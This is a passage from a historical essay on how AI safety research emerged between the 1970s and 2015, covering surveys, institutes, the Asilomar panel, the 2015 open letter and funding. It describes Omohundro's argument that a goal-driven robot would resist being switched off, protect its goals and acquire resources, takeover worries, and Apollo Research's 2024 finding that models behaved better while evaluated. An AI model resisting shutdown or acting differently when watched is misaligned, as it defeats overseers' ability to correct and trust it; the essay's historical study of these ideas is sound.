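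The surveys of 1972 and 2023 are weak evidence of how worried researchers were in the years between. About half of those who answered in 1972 thought the risk was more than negligible, and at least half in 2023 put it at 5 per cent or more. But the first group was 67 people in a small field, and hardly any of them can have been in the second. Researchers were also confident about AI at both times. Michie thought that simple working models of an intelligent system were not far off. In the 1990s, many researchers had just seen their companies close, and those who doubted that they could build an intelligent machine had less reason to fear one.

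Surveys by AI Impacts give some evidence against this last point. Each survey also asked how likely it was that the long-run outcome would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. The median answer was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although over those years researchers came to expect human-level machines 14 years sooner. If their view of the danger depended closely on how soon they expected such machines, the median should have changed too. So the pessimism of the AI winter may have affected researchers' timelines more than their view of the ultimate risk. A reasonable guess is that a sizeable minority of AI researchers in the 1990s, and perhaps half, would have called the risk of a takeover more than negligible if asked.

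That would not contradict Colton's claim that most AI researchers did not share Warwick's forecast. Most didn't share it in 2024 either. Warwick had considered a takeover close to certain, while about three quarters of researchers put the chance of disaster below 25 per cent. But a researcher can reject Warwick's forecast and still think a one-in-ten chance of disaster deserves serious work. Colton's committee could have polled its society's members on this in 2000.

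## When organisations and money arrived

In 1970 Good called for an association to consider the danger from ultraintelligent machines. In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found one, although its first aim was to build such a machine as soon as possible. The main American society of AI researchers held its first symposium on machine ethics in 2005, and the first grant competition for AI safety followed in 2015. Several participants have since described these years, but their accounts don't always match the documents.

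### A weekend in Palo Alto

Around 2000, many of the people who worried about takeover knew each other through the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology non-profit that had promoted Hall's essay. In March 2000 its president, Christine Peterson, sent friends a notice of Hofstadter's Stanford symposium on spiritual robots. Engelbart (2000), the inventor of the computer mouse, was one of those friends. He passed the notice on in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* and asked whether people would become capable enough, soon enough, to deal with such problems.

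In May the Foresight Institute held a weekend meeting in Palo Alto, California, on the theme "Confronting Singularity". The fee was $395 to $595, according to its registration page. Grigg (2000), in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, quoted an announcement that listed Drexler, Joy and Minsky among those due to attend.

Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), the plan for the weekend, included a session by Voss on the risks of "run-away AI". He assumed that human-level AI would probably arrive in five to 30 years and would be able to rewrite its own main goals. He found it hard to see how people could contain, control or outsmart it, and suggested trying to work out what values a rational machine would adopt. Hall planned a session on building machines at least as ethical as people. Bostrom was to help with a session on robotics,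 including whether self-improving AI would run away or meet diminishing returns. That question concerns the weakest step in Good's argument.

They had also found more than 60 others. The weekend's topics included life extension, patents and wireless internet in Tonga. Work on nanotechnology safety was much further along. The institute had held a workshop on safety guidelines for it in February 1999, and Ralph Merkle had attached a draft of the guidelines to his testimony to Congress that June. The same community therefore knew how to turn a distant worry into proposed rules, but for AI it had only held discussion sessions.

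A week later, Brian Atkins told a mailing list that the meeting had been great for networking and funding, but that he had learned little. He thought most participants knew less about the Singularity than some of the list's members did, and was surprised at how conservative many of the participants were. The Foresight Institute planned its next gathering, in September, for 150 people.

### The Singularity Institute changes its aim

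Two months after the Palo Alto weekend, Atkins, his wife Sabine and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Atkinses provided the money. Yudkowsky was 20 and wanted to bring about superhuman AI quickly, which fits his praise of Warwick's attitude the previous October.

The documents suggest that Yudkowsky and the institute turned towards preventing catastrophe gradually, though people often describe the change as a conversion. Ough (2025), for example, wrote in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Yudkowsky's excitement about AI "had turned to terror". Yudkowsky was already working on safety when the institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, nine months after its founding, but he still wanted to build the machine. By about 2010, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's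 aim as reducing the risk of "a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion".

The first organisation devoted to the subject began as a project to speed up AI. It later added safety as an aim, and later still made it the main purpose. It was also very small. In 2006 it was news among its supporters when the investor Peter Thiel offered to match their donations up to a total of $100,000, which would have paid for perhaps one or two researchers for a year.

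### A symposium on machine ethics

In November 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), later renamed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, held a symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen chaired it, according to AAAI's programme for that autumn. AAAI (2005) published papers from the symposium, including one on a mobile robot based on utilitarianism and another on Asimov's laws.

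The author note in Anderson and Anderson's *Robot Be Good*, an article for a general audience, calls the 2005 meeting the "first international symposium on machine ethics". But *A Brief History of Machine Ethics and Related Work* traces a series of workshops back to 2002, three years earlier, when a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, included one on ethical decision-making in humans and AI. Over the years, participants in the series included Allen, Wallach, Bostrom and both Andersons. Like Hall's claim to have written the first book, the symposium's claim depends on the definition. The workshop also covered thought and emotion, so the claim can stand if a "symposium on machine ethics" must be about nothing else.

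Bill Hibbard submitted his paper on superintelligent machines to the 2005 symposium. The reviewers rejected it, though the organisers offered him a poster and a short abstract. In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he blamed poor reviewing. As the rejected author, he was not the best judge of the reviews, and one rejection doesn't show that the organisers wanted to exclude the subject.

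Hibbard also complained that every paper about implementing machine ethics used logic, except one by Marcello Guarini that trained a neural network. None considered reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. A machine that learns this way may find a means of earning the reward that its makers never thought of, and logical rules about duties won't tell them how to choose the reward. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train their leading AI systems, so Hibbard had identified an important gap.

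*The status of machine ethics* (2007), a report on the symposium, still described machine ethics as a "newly emerging field", and its regular meetings, at least, were new.

### What Oxford's institute studied first

Also in 2005, Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. It was funded by James Martin, an entrepreneur and writer on computing, who gave the university more than £70 million. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history by Ough, recounts the institute's "lore" that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors. Ough was franker about the evidence in his book, where he wrote that Martin had died, Bostrom couldn't remember which dinner happened when, and only a second-hand anecdote remained.

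The most detailed account of the institute is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers. Sandberg (2024) called it an epitaph and warned readers that it would not be unbiased. He gave two answers about when the institute took up AI. In a chapter on its research, he wrote that AI had been a major focus "since the earliest days", but in his chapter on its history, he wrote that members had discussed the risk from AI for years but that it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research".

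The evidence supports the second answer. On its first website, in October 2005, the institute said it would study how technology might change human beings. Its first major project, which ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding, was about the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophes, where AI was one of several topics and Yudkowsky spoke. It held its first conference specifically on AI in January 2011, and hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

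Sandberg may have been remembering the conversations accurately, since Bostrom had published a forecast of superintelligence before the institute existed. But someone who reads only the sentence about the earliest days would wrongly conclude that Oxford was already paying for research on AI safety. It first hired someone to do that research six years later.

In its early years, the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and they did some of their work to bring in money. Sandberg quotes an online forum comment complaining that, without unrestricted funding, they had to seek academic grants and do less relevant work. Despite its small staff, the institute published 40 journal papers and 43 articles and book chapters between November 2005 and July 2007. Given these pressures, its output is a poor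 guide to how much anyone in Oxford was working on AI.

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. Participants at the 2011 conference read an early manuscript. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the conference.

### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, commissioned a study of what AI might do to society in the long run. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. They talked by email and phone for several months and then met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

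Three of the 25 panel members, Oren Etzioni, Milind Tambe and Diana Spears, had written the main engineering papers on Asimov's First Law. Spears had published hers as Diana Gordon. Ignorance of that research therefore doesn't explain the panel's conclusions.

The panel had three subgroups, which looked at popular fears and hopes about AI, short-term problems, and ethics and law. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on popular fears and hopes suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

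Horvitz and Selman did not give those reasons in their interim report. They also did not say how many members were sceptical, so the panel's view can't be compared with the proportions in Michie's 1972 poll. A member who put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent might have agreed that it was unlikely and still wanted serious work on the risk.

The panel's members did agree that research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable for reducing unexpected outcomes. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its different kinds, so that they could estimate how likely each was. The short-term subgroup also warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to make computer viruses that learn about their victims.

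Six members were to present the highlights in a one-hour session on 15 July at an international AI conference in Pasadena, according to the conference programme (IJCAI, 2009).

Selman later recalled the meeting differently. About five years afterwards, in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, he described it as "modeled after" a famous 1975 meeting, also at Asilomar. Molecular biologists had met there during a moratorium on some experiments that combined genes from different species, to decide how to make such work safe.

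In 2009 he and Horvitz had been much more careful. They wrote that they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They shared the biologists' general aim of social responsibility and hoped for an equally readable report, but they wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced an urgent problem, while AI researchers were openly disappointed by their field's slow progress.

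Selman's summary of the panel's mood also became milder with time. He remembered a sense that AI needed careful study but not urgent action, which is accurate but leaves out the proposal to reassure the public. By the time of the slides, he thought that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds and that progress was speeding up dramatically. It would be natural for him to remember the panel as a first step towards concern, though in 2009 its members saw much of the concern as something they should correct.

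He acknowledged that researchers still didn't agree on what to do. He thought they might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting face recognition or the software behind self-driving cars would be much harder. He preferred to add safeguards to AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program to monitor them. He called one version of this "Friendly AI by design" and credited it to Russell. The phrase had begun with Yudkowsky, and a co-chair of the sceptical panel was now using it.

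### Russell's change of priorities

Russell and Norvig asked almost exactly the question "What if we succeed?" in their 1995 textbook, although TIME wrote in its 2023 profile of Russell that he became preoccupied with it around 2013.

The profile describes Russell's actions correctly. In 2013, an email from the campaign group Human Rights Watch led him to speak out against autonomous weapons. That September he gave the keynote address at a conference the Oxford institute hosted on the philosophy and theory of AI. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, to work on making AI beneficial to humans. So for at least 18 years before the problem changed his priorities, he was among the researchers who knew of it but were not working on it.

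### The open letter and the first grants

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped create Skype, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. The Oxford institute's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director. In 2014 Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in Boston with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. The new organisations shared people and aims, so counting them overstates how many independent groups had taken up the subject.

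In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. (One of Sandberg's photograph captions misdates it to 2016.) The institute then published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Horvitz, Selman and Russell signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, leading figures in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

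The letter was easy to sign because it did not say that AI might exterminate people, and someone who cared only about reliable self-driving cars could agree with all of it. The signatures are therefore good evidence that safety research had become respectable, but weak evidence that the signatories expected a takeover. The accompanying document of research priorities went further, explaining that a system choosing the best way to complete a task may avoid being switched off, since it can't finish the task if it is off.

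A student who joined Bengio's group at the University of Montreal in 2013, partly out of fear of AI, recalled telling his new colleagues over drinks that superhuman AI would "eat the earth". He remembered everyone looking at him as if he was crazy, and he thought most of them hadn't considered the question. He also remembered Bengio saying that such fears came from reading too much science fiction. By about 2016, people at conferences would listen politely to his explanation of AI safety and then describe their own work.

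He later wrote that virtually everyone had mocked him at first. But an email he sent the group soon after the letter came out was more hopeful. In it he complained that the research priorities lacked urgency, but added that the study of risks from very advanced AI was quickly becoming "a reputable scientific field". The email started a discussion with 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. The mockery may have been real, but the number of replies suggests that the group didn't only want to mock him. He was also describing just one laboratory, and deep learning researchers elsewhere may have reacted differently.

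Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million that January. In July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Some of the money came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grant-maker. Sandberg records that researchers at the Oxford institute received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total awarded.

### Was Musk's money the first?

According to Sandberg's figures, Martin's school at Oxford gave the institute £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 to study future technologies, on top of its original funding. During those years Bostrom was finishing *Superintelligence* and two colleagues were working on technical AI safety. If a million pounds counts as major, Ough was wrong to call Musk's donation "the first major funding for work on AI safety" in his magazine history. In his book, he limited the claim to technical work.

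The narrower claim is more plausible, but the Singularity Institute had already spent years using donations to pay people to work on technical questions. Musk's funding was larger than what came before, and it was the first to reach dozens of university teams at once.

The sums below show how much funding grew. The Oxford money before 2015 paid for all the institute's subjects, so only part of it went to AI.

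| Period | Source and recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Thiel's matching offer to the Singularity Institute | Up to $100,000 |
| 2006–12 | Martin's school to the Future of Humanity Institute | £1.3 million, or about £190,000 a year |
| 2012–14 | The same school to the same institute | £1.2 million, or about £400,000 a year |
| 2015 | First grants from the Future of Life Institute | About $7 million |
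| 2018 | Open Philanthropy to the Future of Humanity Institute | £13.3 million |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy's call for technical AI safety projects | About $40 million |

The £1.3 million was less than 2 per cent of Martin's gift to Oxford. Between 2013 and 2016 the institute also received £900,000 from the reinsurance company Amlin for research unrelated to AI, on how errors in shared models of disasters could cause many insurers to fail at once. Even someone reading the institute's accounts in 2014 would therefore have found it hard to tell how much it was spending on AI safety.

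Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, with grants to be awarded over a few months, was nearly six times the size of the Future of Life Institute's first round. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given the Future of Humanity Institute alone more than $20 million, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*.

The institute grew to about 40 staff before the pandemic, but a large part of the 2018 grant went unspent. Oxford's philosophy faculty had little capacity to process new appointments, and in 2020 it stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds. The institute closed in April 2024.

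## Explanations for the delay

Whether AI safety was neglected until about a decade after the early books depends on which dates are used for the books and for the end of the neglect.

| Starting point | Later event | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| Warwick, *March of the Machines* (1997) | AAAI symposium on machine ethics (2005) | 8 |
| Warwick, *March of the Machines* (1997) | Open letter on robust and beneficial AI (2015) | 18 |
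| Hall, *Beyond AI* (2007) | Open letter (2015) | 8 |
| Weld and Etzioni, "call to arms" (1994) | Open letter (2015) | 21 |

"About a decade" is roughly right for the two eight-year gaps but badly wrong for the others. The symposium also did not lag behind Hall's book, which came out two years later.

There are two delays to explain. Machine ethics did not have its own meeting until 2005, eight years after Warwick's book, when AI was still making slow progress. The field's leaders did not publicly support safety research until ten years after that, in 2015. A good explanation has to account for what changed by 2005 or 2015, since almost any explanation can account for why little happened in the 1990s.

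### The machines were too weak

If researchers ignored the danger because their machines could do so little, concern should have risen soon after the machines improved. The longer delay fits this well. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify objects in photographs. Given five guesses per photograph, their program missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Companies began hiring deep learning researchers in large numbers, and the open letter followed less than three years later.

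The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), gave recent progress in AI as its reason. It listed speech recognition, image classification and translation among the successes, and noted that once such systems make money, even small improvements attract more investment. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced the letter on 11 January and gave the same explanation.

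Progress in AI also changed the mind of at least one important donor. Holden Karnofsky, who helped decide what Open Philanthropy funded, described the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had expected advanced AI to consist of tools, like a map program that suggests a route and leaves the driver to decide, and he had expected people to be able to see how such programs worked. Deep learning and reinforcement learning made him doubt both. He came to think that a program that acts for itself might be easier to build than a tool, and that its builders might not be able to understand how it worked.

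Hinton took longer to change his mind. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed him in 1983, when few researchers shared his faith in neural networks. *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (Wright, 2026) contrasts the "ebullient advocate" of that interview with the "somber sage" who now warns of human extinction. Wright had assumed in 1983 that people would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine, but language models learn to use words by predicting the next one in huge amounts of text, and acquire skills that nobody planned. Wright suspects that even Hinton did not foresee this, and so had much less reason to worry in 1983.

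In *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) reports overhearing Hinton tell Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton had signed the open letter that year, but given his forecast, his reason can't have been that he thought superhuman machines were close.

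The 2005 symposium is the hardest case for this explanation to account for, because it took place seven years before the ImageNet result. A checkers program had worried Wiener, and Bostrom began his book in 2009. Weak machines explain why most researchers waited, but not why a minority worried earlier. Even after the progress of 2012, many prominent researchers still found Bostrom's views implausible in 2015, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, partly because AI could "barely guide robots to open doors".

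### The subject sounded like science fiction

Some researchers may have avoided the subject because they didn't want colleagues to laugh at them. After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he got the impression that their colleagues mostly took no interest in the risk, or avoided discussing it for fear of seeming unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. His evidence is second-hand, but it agrees with the Montreal student's memory of his laboratory.

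The popular books may have made this worse. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, argue that Moravec and Kurzweil gave science fiction a "scientific gloss" and borrowed the structure of Jewish and Christian prophecies about the end of the world. In those prophecies, believers leave a corrupt world and receive new bodies in a perfect one. Moravec similarly described minds leaving slow, mortal brains to live on in computers. Scientists who noticed the resemblance might well have avoided the subject. But the resemblance doesn't make the forecasts wrong, and it is weaker in Warwick's case, since he predicted slavery with no paradise afterward.

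An association with science fiction does not seem to have kept serious work out of print. Clarke, Weld and Etzioni, Gordon, and Pynadath and Tambe all put Asimov or his laws in their titles and published in respectable places. Editors evidently didn't mind a reference to Asimov in a paper about deleting files or scheduling meetings. The stigma was probably attached to takeover, which none of those papers forecast.

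The timing is an even bigger problem for this explanation, because the subject still sounded like science fiction until at least 2015. "Doomsday" was one of the *New York Times* subject headings that stood out in its AI coverage between 2010 and 2015, and Karnofsky met the reluctant researchers only a year before Bostrom's book. People did fear ridicule, but they overcame that fear while the films and robot pictures were still common.

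### The messengers lacked credibility

The argument may have been neglected because of who made it. Warwick had a chip implanted in his arm and a reputation for seeking publicity, and Yudkowsky had no university post. If this explanation is right, the same argument should have been received much better when someone more respectable made it.

Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and thought it made much the same points that the Singularity Institute had been making without much success, but more clearly and carefully. He would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem, and Karnofsky heard that many of the book's points were new to people in the field. Khatchadourian likewise thought Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of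 analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academia.

Bostrom's success is not clear evidence that credibility mattered, because machines had also improved and he may have succeeded partly by writing a better book. But Karnofsky's account shows how a lack of credibility can sustain itself. Between 2007 and 2012 he considered the Singularity Institute's lack of impressive endorsements the most important fact about it. He assumed that some experts had strong objections but weren't bothering to reply. He later concluded that no such experts existed, because no academic field was responsible for the question.

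A donor can easily mistake experts' silence about a warning for a judgement that the warning is wrong. If every structural engineer ignores a warning about a bridge, it probably is wrong, because judging whether bridges are safe is their job. In 2007 nobody had the equivalent job for superintelligence. AI researchers had spent their careers getting programs to work at all, and were silent mostly because they hadn't looked into the question. If many donors and scientists take each other's silence for a considered judgement, they can all go on ignoring a subject that none of them has examined.

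Bill Joy is the strongest counterexample to the view that early warnings failed because of who gave them. Readers took him seriously in 2000, and Wiener, Good and Minsky had been at least as eminent, but none of them started a field. Fame could get people to listen, but it did not give them research to do. Joy proposed that people stop doing certain research, so a young computer scientist who agreed with him would have had no experiment to run.

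### Several authors welcomed takeover or thought it inevitable

Moravec told humans to retire gracefully, Minsky called robots our children, and Warwick suggested little except joining the machines. A reader who believed them might have concluded that there was no useful safety work to do. De Garis came close to that conclusion because he expected any safeguard to fail and any ban to lead to war.

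Despair explains fairly well why these authors did not start research programmes, but it explains much less about everybody else. Most of Warwick's reviewers thought his forecast was wrong, as did most AI researchers, if Colton was right about them, so it can't have led them to despair.

Hall and Yudkowsky are even stronger evidence that believing machines would inevitably surpass humans did not discourage safety work. Both expected this to happen whatever anyone did, and both took it as a reason to start work on the machines' morals. Yudkowsky even wanted it to happen sooner. Expecting such machines gives people more reason to prepare, as long as they think preparation might help. The belief that nothing will help does stop the work, but among the main authors only de Garis came close to holding it.

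### Nobody had stated a problem that researchers could solve

Warwick based his case for a machine "will to survive" on selection, which can favour obedience just as easily. Two later papers made the argument much harder to dismiss and gave engineers something more definite to work on.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper the American AI researcher Steve Omohundro wrote for a conference in early 2008, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still be dangerous. In the talk he gave there, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he used the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. His argument has four main steps:

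1. The robot chooses whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. It doesn't matter whether its makers used neural networks or logical rules.
2. Improving its own software would help it play better from then on, so it has a reason to improve itself. But a change that made it prefer checkers would be a disaster by its present standards, so it also has a reason to protect its goal.
3. If somebody turns it off, it plays no more chess. It therefore has a reason to stop them.
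4. More computers and more energy would help it play more and better chess, so it has a reason to acquire them, whoever owns them now.

The third step does not require an instinct for survival. Suppose the robot expects to win 10,000 more games if it stays on, and none if its owner unplugs it. It could lock the door, but that would take time in which it could have won 100 games. If *p* is the chance that locking the door works, the robot gains 10,000*p* − 100 games on average, so locking the door is worthwhile whenever *p* is more than 1 per cent. The same reasoning applies to a robot that delivers parcels.

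Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". That qualification makes them an engineering problem, because designers can try to counteract them. For instance, a designer could credit the robot with 10,000 wins if its owner unplugs it. The robot would then have no reason to lock the door, but also no reason to report a loose plug. If the credit were slightly too large, it would unplug itself. Researchers can prove things about such schemes, compare them and look for better ones, which nobody could do with Warwick's gladiators.

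He also used an old result from economics to argue that a self-improving machine would make its goals consistent. Somebody with inconsistent goals, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, will drive in circles and run out of petrol. A machine that noticed such a flaw in itself would have a reason to fix it, and would end up acting as though it were maximising a single score. This argument applies only to a machine that can examine itself and plan for the future. Deep Blue could choose good chess moves, but it had no representation of itself as a machine that could be unplugged.

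Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence can in principle have almost any ultimate goal. A superintelligent machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis contradicts both Hall's hope that morality comes with understanding and Warwick's assumption that clever machines would treat people as people treat cattle. Bostrom also warned against imagining machines with human passions.

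He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. To show that this can exist without sensible aims, he borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Such a man might compare surgeons' prices and book an operation without anaesthetic for next Tuesday, which would be skilful planning even though people may call him irrational.

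Skill at finding means, which is what Bostrom calls intelligence, is what makes a machine dangerous, even if one could object that he wins this point by definition because such skill doesn't include good ends. A critic who wants the word "intelligence" to include wisdom still has to show that engineers can't build the skill without the wisdom. A better objection is that the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones companies will build, and Bostrom acknowledged that it didn't make any particular goal easy to install.

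Bostrom agreed with most of Omohundro's reasoning but disliked the word "drive". He pointed out that people file tax returns to keep out of trouble, not because they have a drive to do it. A machine could likewise value its survival only as a means. He also noticed that software can copy itself, so a machine might accept deletion if a copy with the same goal carried on, because it would value keeping the goal more than surviving. Unlike Warwick, he thought a machine with no will to survive could still resist correction.

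The lack of a well-defined problem does not fully explain the delay, because stating one was not enough to start a field. Weld and Etzioni did so in 1994, with an algorithm, and got two replies in seven years. Omohundro gave his talk in March 2008, but the panel at Asilomar was still sceptical about loss of control in February 2009. Well-defined problems mattered later, when they gave people who had begun to worry something to work on. Omohundro, Hibbard, Etzioni and Weld all signed the open letter, which referred to "concrete research directions that can be pursued today".

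### There were no posts or grants

Academics need salaries, and in the 1990s nobody advertised jobs in AI safety. The economist Robin Hanson also thinks academics choose topics that let them show how impressive they are and neglect important ones that don't, as he explains in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. A graduate student in 1997 could impress a hiring committee with a faster planning algorithm, but hardly with an essay on whether AI would one day enslave people.

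In January 2015, interest from AI researchers came before the money, which suggests that a lack of funding was not the main obstacle. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre, reported more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories on 11 January. Musk announced his $10 million on 15 January, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. The campaign described the institute behind the letter as run by volunteers. Open Philanthropy had put its own investigation on hold until the Puerto Rico conference, so it too was waiting to see what AI researchers thought.

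Some signatories may have guessed, only four days ahead, that money was coming. But they included the heads of well-funded laboratories, who hardly needed it. Money doesn't seem to explain the earlier work either, since Danielson, Gips and Gordon all wrote about machine morality or safe agents while employed to do other things. The lack of funding better explains why there were still so few such researchers. A professor can write a paper on an unfashionable subject out of curiosity, but she needs grants to hire students who would write more.

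The lack of funding was also tied to the subject's lack of credibility. Donors were waiting for experts to endorse it, but hardly anyone could afford to become an expert until donors paid for the work. Thiel and Martin provided some funding before 2015 because they were willing to support ideas that most specialists had not approved.

### Was the delay a mistake?

Hanson, who argued about AI with Yudkowsky for years on a blog they shared, doubts that the delay was a mistake. He thinks people should usually deal with a problem once it has taken shape, because by then they will know more and have more money to spend if they have invested it. A donor who invested £1 million in 1997 at 5 per cent a year, after inflation, would have had about £2.4 million when the open letter came out in 2015.

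Hanson also thinks that useful safety work needs a design to examine. Engineers planning a nuclear power station can ask what happens if a particular pipe bursts or strut breaks, but they can't do this for power stations in general. He told AI Impacts to imagine asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or addiction to social media. He also worried that decades of false alarms would leave the public unwilling to listen when the danger was real, just as he thinks it has stopped listening to enthusiasts for space colonies.

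In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he applied this to loss of control. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stops sending cars, he argued, the company will notice and replace it. An AI taking over a whole firm would resemble a coup by the firm's managers, which owners already know how to guard against. Competing AIs would also keep each other in check. Medvedev and Aldasheva had said something similar about Warwick, and both arguments have the same weakness, since competitors built the same way may share the same fault.

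Hanson accepts that early work would make sense if AI were likely to arrive in one sudden leap. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If progress is gradual, there is almost no chance of superhuman AI next year. If AI instead depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about 1 in 200 every year, which he agrees would be high enough to act on. He considers such leaps unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements. Railway engines, for example, got faster and more efficient fairly smoothly.

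Hanson estimated in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away. He based this on asking experienced researchers how far their specialities had come in 20 years, and he warned that the method would fail if the way the field made progress changed, which it probably has. The researchers who answered the 2024 survey put the chance that machines will outdo people at every task by 2042 at 50%, and Wright's examples of skills that appeared without anyone designing them are hard to fit into a steady extrapolation. As of 2026, Hanson's date therefore looks much too late. But his argument for waiting in the 1990s doesn't depend on that estimate, because in 1997 nobody knew what kind of program would matter.

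Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project that some kinds of work are worth more if done early. He agreed that people see distant problems poorly, which favours waiting. But changing the direction of a field is easier before thousands of people have committed themselves to it. Some research has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people later can't make up for the lost years. A small group can also grow if its first members train others.

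A research field can grow faster than invested money. If ten researchers had started in 1997 and their number had doubled every five years, there would have been about 120 in 2015, a twelvefold increase, while the invested money would have grown to 2.4 times its original value. But the researchers would have needed something worthwhile to teach their students. A group that spent those 18 years refining rules for planners would have had to learn different methods when neural networks became dominant.

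The other reply is that people may not get a second attempt at controlling AI. Cars became safer because people studied crashes, each of which killed only a few people. If a machine that has escaped control can prevent anyone from correcting it, nobody will be able to apply the lessons of the first serious failure. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Karnofsky argued that people therefore can't rely on solving AI's problems gradually as they arise, which is how they usually handle new technologies.

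Some recent evidence supports both sides. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, let models find a fake memo saying they were still under evaluation and would not be deployed if they failed. According to Wright, several models did more of what the evaluators wanted during the test than afterwards. Hanson could fairly say that the problem appeared in a laboratory, in systems too weak to do much harm, while there was still time to study it. But he advises waiting until a fault is visible, and models that behave better while being checked could hide the fault.

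Whether the delay was a mistake depends on the kind of work. An engineer in 1997 could not have tested a language model, and most of what she could have built would now be obsolete. But the reasoning was available much earlier. Omohundro relied on a theory of rational choice that economists had developed between the 1940s and the early 1960s. Bostrom noted that his thesis could draw support from David Hume's 18th-century view that beliefs alone can't motivate action, though it did not depend on that view. Either argument could have appeared in 1970, when Good asked for an association, and could have made much of the discussion among Warwick's reviewers about whether robots would want slaves unnecessary.

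This part of the work would have needed few people. Hanson himself doesn't think the right number is ever zero, since somebody has to keep asking whether it is time to start, and he told AI Impacts that a dozen could be fine. There were almost that many in the 1990s, but they worked in different departments, mostly hadn't read each other, and had no reason to meet.
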